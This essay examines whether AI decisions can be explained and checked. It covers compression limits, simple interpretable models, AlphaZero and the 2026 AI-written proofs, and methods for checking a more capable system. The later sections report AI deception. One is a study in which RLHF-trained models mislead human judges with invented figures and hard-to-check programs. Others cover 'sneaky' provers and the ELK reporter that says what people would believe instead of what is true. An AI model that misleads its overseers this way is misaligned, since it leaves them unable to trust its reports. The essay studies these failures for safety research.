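The theorem guarantees only that at least one output will be wrong, which may not matter. Suppose the even-number rule for loans has an exception for one combination of the hundred answers, chosen by tossing coins. Stating the exact rule then takes about 100 extra bits to identify the exception. The rule without the exception is simpler and gives the wrong output for about one in $10^{30}$ possible applications.

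Matching every output doesn't make an explanation faithful either. Rudin discusses models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the available data, so a rule that mentions race could closely reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal record. By Rao's measure, this rule would be a good explanation, even though the model doesn't use race.

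The theorem also doesn't show whether a particular network has a short exact description. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved the stronger result that any consistent set of axioms has a limit above which it can't be used to prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. The limit is roughly the length of a program that lists everything the axioms imply, which is tiny compared with billions of weights. Researchers who fail to find a shorter description of a large network therefore can't use Kolmogorov complexity to prove that none exists.

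### Explaining one region of inputs

An explanation can be much shorter if it has to cover only some inputs. Rao considers a network whose $d$ input features run from 0 to 1, and whose output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input. One way to describe the whole network is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and record the output at the center of each cell. To keep every error below $\delta$, the number of cells must be about

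$$\left(\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\delta}\right)^d$$

With ten features, $L = 1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, each feature has to be split into 16 parts, which gives $16^{10}$ cells, or about 1.1 trillion. An eleventh feature makes the table about 31 times as long. Some networks, such as those that just add up their inputs, have much shorter descriptions.

An explanation that only has to cover applicants within a distance of 0.1 from a particular one can be a single number, because their scores differ from that applicant's by at most 0.1. Such an explanation shows only that similar applicants get similar scores. Rao states that the explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of the region's size, but the proof works only for regions so small that the output hardly changes. In a larger region, the explanation would also have to record how the output varies, and the proof does not count that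 added length.

The general point doesn't depend on that proof. An explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate in each region, so covering one region never requires a longer explanation than covering them all, and it may require a much shorter one. For example, a network might combine a hundred features in complicated ways for most applicants but approve everyone with a high income and no debts. One sentence would explain its decisions for that whole group.

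Real inputs also occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If a thousand features mostly vary together, so that actual cases differ in only about ten independent ways, the exponent in the size of the table is 10 instead of 1,000. Rao presents this as a more hopeful result for networks with many inputs. The resulting explanation is accurate for the kinds of cases that occur but may be wrong about unusual ones.

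### How much accuracy a shorter explanation can keep

Another way to shorten an explanation is to let it be wrong sometimes. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the shortest possible length for each error rate. The hardest case is a function with no pattern. Suppose a coin toss decides the output for each combination of 20 yes-or-no answers. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, so the complete table has 1,048,576 bits.

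A description that is right about 75% of the inputs can be much shorter. The obvious method is to store half of the table and guess the rest, which takes 524,288 bits. Dividing the table into groups of three outputs and storing only the more common output in each group takes only about 350,000 bits. In a quarter of the groups all three outputs are the same, so the stored bit is right about all of them. In the other groups it is right about two of the three, so the average is again 75%.

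More elaborate codes for larger groups do better still. If $D$ is the share of inputs on which the description may be wrong, the limit for long tables is

$$\text{bits} \approx 2^{20}\,\bigl[1 + D\log_2 D + (1-D)\log_2(1-D)\bigr]$$

For $D = 0.25$, the bracket is about 0.189 and the limit is about 198,000 bits.

| Share of inputs on which the description is right | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,048,576 |
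| 99% | 964,000 |
| 90% | 557,000 |
| 75% | 198,000 |
| 60% | 30,500 |
| 50% | 0 |

Rao gives a much higher requirement for random functions, stating that almost the full table is needed to do better than 75%. The 90% row shows that this is too high. His proof supports a minimum of only about 189,000 bits, which is consistent with the table.

Accepting errors on a quarter of the inputs therefore shortens the explanation by about four fifths. But 198,000 bits is still about 25,000 characters of random-looking text. A function like this has no comprehensible explanation, even a rough one. This supports Yampolskiy's conclusion better than the counting argument does, because it also rules out short explanations that are only mostly right.

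But a useful network can't be entirely like this. If its correct outputs followed no pattern, it would be right about new cases only half the time. A network that does well on new cases has learned some regularity, though describing that regularity may take a very long text.

### Explaining a system that writes text

Suzuki and Wang extend the compression argument to systems that produce text or images. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the system does it well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful, by which they mean that one can calculate the system's exact output probabilities from it. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

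$$\text{length of explanation} + \log_2\frac{1}{Q(y \mid x)} \ge C(y \mid x)$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system assigns to the correct output $y$ for the input $x$, and $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probabilities of all outputs, and then needs about $\log_2(1/Q)$ more bits to pick out the correct one. The explanation and these extra bits together describe $y$, so their total length can't be less than $C(y \mid x)$.

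Suppose the shortest program for the correct output takes 10,000 bits and the system gives that output a probability of $2^{-3000}$. The explanation must then be at least about 7,000 bits long, or 1,000 characters at seven bits each.

This is a modest requirement. If a system always gives the same reply to a certain prompt, "it prints this text", followed by the text, is a completely faithful explanation by this definition. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a loan decision, the output is a single bit, so the theorem requires practically nothing. Suzuki and Wang also apply it to explanations of a whole system, which must be at least about as long as an explanation of any one output. But that gives the same low minimum, far below the size of a language model. They advise explaining the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use, and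 this advice doesn't depend on how strong the theorem is.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In another argument, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from those axioms. Yampolskiy likens decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

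Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of why a network gave a certain output. The network reaches its output after a finite number of multiplications and additions, and a list of them proves that these weights and this input lead to that output. The statements that can't be proved concern infinitely many cases, for instance that no whole number has a certain property. The list of calculations may be billions of lines long, but the compression argument already covers the problem of length.

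The theorem could matter for explaining why a decision is right. Suppose a system recommends a program because the program will never crash on any input. This claim covers infinitely many cases, and it might be true but unprovable from the accepted axioms. The system could then explain why it made the claim, perhaps by citing tests, but couldn't prove it.

Yampolskiy doesn't show that any actual decision matches an unprovable statement, so the argument has the same gap as the counting argument. Many decisions certainly don't match one. Chess has a finite number of positions, so if a move forces a win, a proof exists, however long. Whether an applicant will repay a loan is a question about the world, for which a lender has evidence instead of proof. Yampolskiy acknowledges that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning, and uses the translation only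 to show that explanation is impossible in some cases.

### The cost of making only explainable decisions

One way to avoid unexplainable decisions is to build systems that make only decisions they can explain. Yampolskiy objects that such a system would not always make the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. Rudin, a computer scientist who builds simple models for medicine and criminal justice, argues that choosing a simple model often sacrifices little or no accuracy, and she calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand.

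Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well at predicting who would be arrested within two years:

- Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
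- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

$$\text{cost} = \text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point.

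The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin suspects that COMPAS would be easy to understand if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organizers told entrants to build a complex model and then explain it. But according to Rudin, simple models performed just as well on the data, and one she had helped to build won a prize.

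A simple model can even be more accurate in practice. It may need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms on fixed data varied by at most 1%. Being able to understand the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could then find and correct errors in the data.

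Rudin also suggests why simple, accurate models might be common. Many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and the larger this group of models, called a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical data and doesn't guarantee that any particular task has a simple, accurate model.

Other studies mostly support her on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding on such data. But simple models are sometimes less accurate, and whether the difference matters depends on the decision. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues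 on 16 tasks from drug research, in which complex models were slightly more accurate. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

*XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network that makes its predictions from features people can interpret. The network beat simpler models on nearly all of the test datasets and came close to the best complex ones. Most of the accuracy the simpler models lacked could therefore be gained without making the model entirely opaque.

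Finding a good simple model can also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for building such models on 216 datasets. The methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. On yes-or-no problems, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably indicate which one to choose.

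Rudin's case is weaker for images and sound, where the inputs are pixels or sound waves with no individual meaning. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters there. Her example of a solution is a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training images and adding up the similarities. This network was about as accurate as the ordinary ones it was based on. However, a deep network still computes the features it compares, so a reader can follow the final sum but not how each similarity was computed.

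None of this evidence shows that a simple model could replace a language model. Suzuki and Wang point out that computers couldn't generate text well until large language models arrived. They suggest that no short program ever will, but call this a hypothesis that calculation can't confirm. For now, a text generator simple enough for a person to follow in full would perform far worse than current language models, so Yampolskiy is right about the loss of performance in this case.

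That loss of performance comes from requiring the whole model to be simple. Requiring a short exact reason for each decision is less restrictive, as the credit model with hundreds of rules shows. A system that followed this requirement would lose performance only when every option with such a reason was worse than the best option. Neither Yampolskiy nor Rudin measures how often that happens.

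## What people can understand of a system that knows more than they do

Yampolskiy's second thesis, incomprehensibility, is that even if a system could explain every decision exactly, no human could completely understand some of the explanations. Unlike the compression argument, this thesis is about the limits of the reader. Yampolskiy points out that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements. A person could read any line of the tree and still not understand the network.

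He concedes that people might understand everything if they had infinite time, so the thesis is about practical limits. Some of these limits are easier to get around than others.

### Length, missing concepts and working memory

The simplest obstacle is length. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. At ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 6,000 working days, or 24 years, to read the code. A hundred people could finish in three months, but each would have read only 1% of it. Software can check the proof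 for them, which is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether it is correct.

People may also lack a concept that an explanation depends on. Someone who doesn't know what a cell is won't understand conception any better after reading a longer text about cells. Learning a concept takes time and often a teacher, but a person who has learned it can teach others. Teamwork therefore helps more with missing concepts than with the length of an explanation.

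Working memory, the number of items a person can keep in mind at once, is the hardest of these limits to change. Yampolskiy puts it at about seven items for people and billions for a computer. Extra time doesn't increase it, and teamwork helps little because someone still has to see how the items fit together. Notation helps most, because writing stores items outside the head and a name lets a reader treat many items as one, as when a programmer uses a function called "sort" without thinking about the 50 lines inside it. But this works only if the explanation divides into parts that make sense separately. A table of a million random outputs has no such parts, so better notation wouldn't make it easier to understand.

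### The five-year-old and the IQ of 250

Yampolskiy compares people seeking explanations from a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to a five-year-old asking where babies come from. The parents might say that a seed from the daddy joins an egg in the mommy's tummy, and leave out DNA. A younger child may hear that the stork brings babies. Yampolskiy expects the gap between adults and a superintelligence to be at least as large as the one between children and adults, so people would get explanations that are greatly oversimplified or false.

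In this example, the answer about the seed and the egg is still better than the one about the stork, because it lets a child correctly infer that a baby has two biological parents and grows inside its mother. A simplified explanation can therefore support correct predictions, which is what simulatability measures.

The child can also learn about DNA ten years later, but a child's brain is still developing and an adult's won't grow in the same way. Adults do have tools that a five-year-old lacks. They can read, write, use notation and look things up, and with pencil and paper they can follow any single step of a calculation. But they may be unable to understand what millions of such steps do together.

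Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. The number means little, because IQ measures a person's rank among other people, not an amount of intelligence. On most tests the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in $10^{23}$ would reach it, and the highest score among eight billion people would be expected to be about 195. If everyone became much more intelligent, test makers would reset the average to 100, and nobody would score 250 even then.

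The intelligence needed to understand a concept isn't fixed. In the 17th century only a few leading mathematicians could use calculus, and now many teenagers learn it, thanks to better notation and teaching.

Yampolskiy gives some better evidence that ability limits what people learn. On the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, students who planned to study mathematical sciences averaged 163 on the quantitative part, while those who planned to study history averaged 148. Interest and earlier training explain part of that difference, and the scores don't show that any idea is beyond everyone. A more direct test is whether experts can learn from AI systems that already outperform them.

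### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move, the 37th of the game, that experts at first could not understand. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) cites the move as an unintelligible solution that people later called ingenious, and argues that rejecting every solution people don't thoroughly understand would waste much of what AI can do. The episode shows that experts can come to appreciate an unfamiliar idea, but it doesn't show that they can learn to use it.

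Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Their method had four steps:

1. **Find candidate concepts.** Compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a weaker line that it had considered. Look for a direction in activation space that consistently separates the preferred lines from the weaker ones.
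2. **Keep the new ones.** Drop a concept if patterns from human games describe it as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games do.
3. **Keep the teachable ones.** Take an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and train it on positions that illustrate the concept. Keep the concept if this student then chooses the full-strength program's moves more often in new positions.
4. **Teach people.** Have grandmasters solve some positions, show them AlphaZero's choices, and test them on new positions that involve the same concepts.

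The third step, testing each concept on a program first, is useful because a direction in activation space may separate good lines from bad ones without corresponding to anything a player could learn from examples. The test takes few resources and saves the grandmasters' time for concepts that at least one student program has learned.

All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before it, though some improved much more than others. The study had only four players, few positions and no comparison group, so practice or luck could explain part of the improvement. The players also saw only moves, with no explanation in words, so the study doesn't show whether they grasped the concept the researchers had found or another idea that led to the same moves. The result is still good evidence against the strongest version of Yampolskiy's analogy, because the players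 apparently learned something from a system that would beat any of them, while a five-year-old can't learn genetics from a few examples.

### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

A much larger test began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

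The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough.

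Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper on the first evening. In messages Aaronson published, she called it impossible to read without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule that out. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She could already identify the main new idea, a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test", but she suspected a more natural proof might exist.

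Much of what she complained about was bad writing, which is easier to fix than any of the limits on human readers. The strange code is more likely to involve a concept that those readers lack.

#### Certainty without understanding

To rely on a result that Lean has checked, a reader only has to understand what the theorem says. For example, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) found the formal statement of the matrix multiplication theorem short and readable, although the paper behind it has 111 pages. The statement defines which programs qualify, counts each operation as one unit, and specifies how fast the minimum number of operations grows with the size of the matrices.

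Lean can make a mathematician sure that a theorem is true without showing why. By November 25, Aaronson (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*) was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise, but he thought it might take years to understand the solutions. He wrote in an update to his October post that understanding still matters because mathematicians who grasped the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

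#### How people worked through one of the proofs

The most thoroughly studied result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with $n$ rows, takes about $n^3$ operations by the school method. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. OpenAI's October proof lowered it to 2.25 by showing that faster methods must exist, without constructing one.

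Researchers filled this gap within four weeks. On October 27, Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explained the proof for other specialists. Three days later, Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave a self-contained proof that constructs the algorithm.

Pass starts from a step in OpenAI's proof that saves multiplications of polynomials, which are expressions such as $3 + 2z$. Suppose the task is to multiply one polynomial $A$ by three others, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$. Multiply $A$ by only two combinations, $P_1 - zP_2$ and $P_2 - zP_3$, then multiply the second result by $z$ and add it to the first:

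$$A(P_1 - zP_2) + zA(P_2 - zP_3) = AP_1 - z^2AP_3$$

The terms with $P_2$ cancel. Multiplying by $z^2$ shifts a polynomial's coefficients by two places. If $AP_1$ has at most two coefficients, it doesn't overlap with the other product, and we can read both off the sum. Subtraction then gives $AP_2$, so two multiplications have produced three products.

This saves nothing yet, because the combinations are longer than the original polynomials. But when there are more polynomials, a gap opens between the two products that remain in the sum, and Pass uses it to carry part of one more product. Now $c$ multiplications give $c + 2$ results. Repeating the trick in many variables yields algorithms with any exponent above

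$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{\log\bigl(1 + 3/(c-1)\bigr)}{\log(1 + 2/c)}$$

The 2 in this formula comes from the two extra results, and the 3 from the extra length of the polynomials. For $c = 10$, the formula gives 2.367, slightly better than the old record. It gives 2.261 for $c = 100$ and 2.251 for $c = 1{,}000$. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

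A reader who follows this can see where the number comes from, which a Lean certificate doesn't show. Other researchers could also work out what happens when the problem changes. Maier reports that Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this type of argument can't reach an exponent below 9/4. That is strong evidence of understanding, because repeating the explanation wouldn't have been enough to do it. Simulatability tests use changed inputs for the same reason.

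On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm of any type can do better than 9/4. The proof's outline is fairly easy to follow. If a better algorithm existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows. Most of the 111 pages show how the shrinking works. This part is new and depends on other new manuscripts. Six days after the release, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist.

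#### Simpler proofs and familiar ideas

As with matrix multiplication, people soon had a more readable version of the proof of the Komlós conjecture. The conjecture, now a theorem, concerns lists of arrows of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions. It states that one can reverse some of the arrows so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed limit, however many arrows there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, from an AI research agent, was quite technical. Much of its machinery turned out to be unnecessary if one didn't need the best possible limit, and Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof.

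*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a similar case. In April, Liam Price submitted a solution, produced with GPT-5.4 Pro, to a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Other people interpreted the model's approach and rewrote it in readable form. In May, a group that included Price and Terence Tao published a cleaner proof.

These successes may not be typical. Researchers choose famous problems and rarely publish papers about proofs they couldn't simplify. The readers also had AI help, so their speed doesn't show what people could have done alone.

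*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the broadest look at the October release, also relied on AI, which read the proofs for 38 of the 372 problems and searched for earlier versions of their main ideas. Some ideas, including the code in the Unique Games proof, appeared to be new. But the proofs often used established methods in new settings, and Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest ones in modern mathematics. These judgments are provisional, and the sample favors prominent problems.

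Within two days of the release, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions deeply creative. An expert who knows the techniques used in a proof has a good chance of understanding it, even if no one had thought of combining them before.

AI proofs differ from human ones in style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs in the earlier results they used. Differences were more likely for propositions with more complex proofs. But people have understood these propositions for over two thousand years, so an unfamiliar proof doesn't have to involve an idea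 that people can't understand.

So far, length, density and poor writing seem to have slowed readers more than unlearnable concepts have. Two months is too short to tell whether any of the proofs contains a concept that people can't learn, and these systems may be far less capable than the superintelligence Yampolskiy has in mind.

#### Why a theorem is true and how the system found it

Even someone who fully understands a proof learns only why the theorem is true, not what made the system try a strange code or how many other approaches failed first. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these summaries "reasoning traces", but they were compressed accounts written afterward and, like any other self-explanation, may be unfaithful.

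A mathematician can check a proof without knowing this history. Decisions about loan applicants and patients rest on evidence instead of proof, so the people affected usually need to know what the system based a decision on to judge it. Experts' progress with the proofs therefore shows that people can learn what a more capable system has discovered, but it is much weaker evidence that they can understand the system itself.

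### Training models to write for their readers

People had to do much of the work of making the October proofs readable, but developers can also reward a model for being easy to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school-level math problems. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Training repeats three steps:

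1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it accepts.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from accepting text that only looks like a good solution, so the helpful prover must write solutions that a less capable reader can check.

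The researchers also gave the solutions to people with limited time. These people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the reward came from the verifier rather than a person. By contrast, when training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

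The helpful prover, trained to be readable as well as correct, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. To avoid this loss, one model could find the answer and another could write it up for readers. This could work well for mathematics, where a readable proof is valuable whoever found it. But for a medical diagnosis, the second model might write a plausible case for a conclusion that the first had reached for other reasons. The experiment also used problems that its readers could have solved themselves, so it doesn't show how well the method works with ideas that are new to them.

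People may struggle to understand a system's unfamiliar ideas because they lack words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models categorize the world differently, so communication between them requires new words for concepts that only one side has. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

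Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training only each word's embedding on examples of the responses they wanted, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. In both cases, people taught the model a concept they already had. A word for a concept that only the model has would be harder to produce, because a person would have to learn the concept from examples, as chess grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

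In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models act as teachers. Such a model would keep track of what a user knows, choose explanations to match, and help the user understand the model better over the course of a conversation. It could detect that a user lacks a concept and introduce it first, which a fixed list of reasons can't do.

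The proposal is hard to test because the user's replies influence the explanation. Two people may learn different things from the same model, and a good result may be due as much to the user as to the model. Kim and colleagues also accept that such conversations may explain the model less completely than inspecting its internals would. They consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model may be trying to deceive the user.

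## Checking explanations from a system more capable than the checker

A model can adapt its explanations to what its users know, but users who know less than the model can't easily tell a correct explanation from a persuasive one, so their approval is a risky reward for training. The reward can also come from a program that compares an explanation with what the model does when its input changes, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the model decides.

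### What human approval teaches

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favors answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes, using models with 7 billion weights that are long out of date.

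In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering then had three minutes, with access to the passage, to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

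For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on general ratings of chatbots and one based on people's judgments of arguments in this task. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

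| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented figures about how much open-access publishing would add to the British economy, and the judge cited these figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

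Other researchers later found serious flaws in the question task. The reward models never saw the passage, and the model in training saw only the beginning, which was not enough to answer the question in about 88% of cases. The researchers repeated the version with general ratings, using complete passages, a newer model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose to about 70%. Even with shortened passages, the newer model and prompts prevented the reward from rising while accuracy fell. The researchers did not repeat the test with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that real judges often can't check a long text in the time they have.

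The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where the reward can usually depend on the relevant facts. It is more informative about judges who can't see those facts, because they can only reward what sounds right. People rating a much more capable system would often be in that position. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. Prover-verifier games also depend on known correct answers, which nobody has for the hardest questions.

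### Rewarding explanations that match the model's behavior

Suppose a system that reads chest scans better than any doctor reports that its diagnosis depended on a faint shadow. Doctors may not know why the shadow matters, but a technician can erase it from the scan, run the system again and see whether the diagnosis changes. This comparison is no harder to make for a more capable system, so a reward based on it could still work even if the system far outperforms the people checking it.

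Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general form of this reward. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, while their method also scores how a group of answers fit together. Training tries to increase

$$\text{performance} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is 0 if the answers in a group are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. One of the answers can be a description of the model's own behavior, such as "I would refuse the first request but not the second." The other two are its responses to those requests. If the description is right for 90 of 100 such groups, the average is −0.1. The first term is necessary because a model could be perfectly consistent by refusing everything and saying so.

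A program can check a claim like this without an outside source of truth. A free-form explanation is harder to score because someone has to work out what it implies for a changed input. The usual solution is to measure simulatability, which is how well the explanation helps a predictor anticipate the model's outputs, but the result depends on the predictor. Explanations from models trained on CHIVE data helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

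A more basic limitation is that rerunning a model shows what its answer depends on, but not whether the answer is true. Erasing the shadow can confirm that it led to a cancer diagnosis, but the patient may not have cancer. If the system has information about the patient that the doctors lack, they also need it to report that information.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report information that it has but people can't check. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. Another program searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

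Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the trick in some form to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

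Training could produce two very different reporters. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor knows into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. Suppose people label 1,000 simple plans whose results they can see clearly:

| Plan | Where the diamond is | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
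| 900 plans that work | In the vault | There | There | There |
| 100 obvious thefts | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A later theft, hidden by a picture | Gone | None | Gone | There |

Both reporters match all 1,000 labels and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel ten of the plans, the simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000. The translator scores 990, so training favors the wrong reporter.

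The same problem affects self-explanations. A system could say it chose a plan because the plan keeps the diamond safe. It might say this because it is true or because people would believe it.

#### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned, so they reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which training could still produce a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

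One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who considers only a few others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training and loses reward, but one that simulates an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses does not. The second reporter would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

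AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but extracting knowledge in a form people can learn may take much more computing than training the predictor did. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far less computing than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

A third proposal skips the teaching and searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the video best. But the resulting picture may not contain anything recognizable as a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question.

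#### Penalties for the human simulator

Other remedies keep the labels and penalize the simulator for how it works. A penalty on size could favor the translator, which needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while a simulator needs a model of how people think. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If that model takes 10 million bits, the penalty favors a translator with a 1-million-bit dictionary, but it favors the simulator if a larger predictor requires a 100-million-bit dictionary. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that well-chosen training questions would make the time penalty work.

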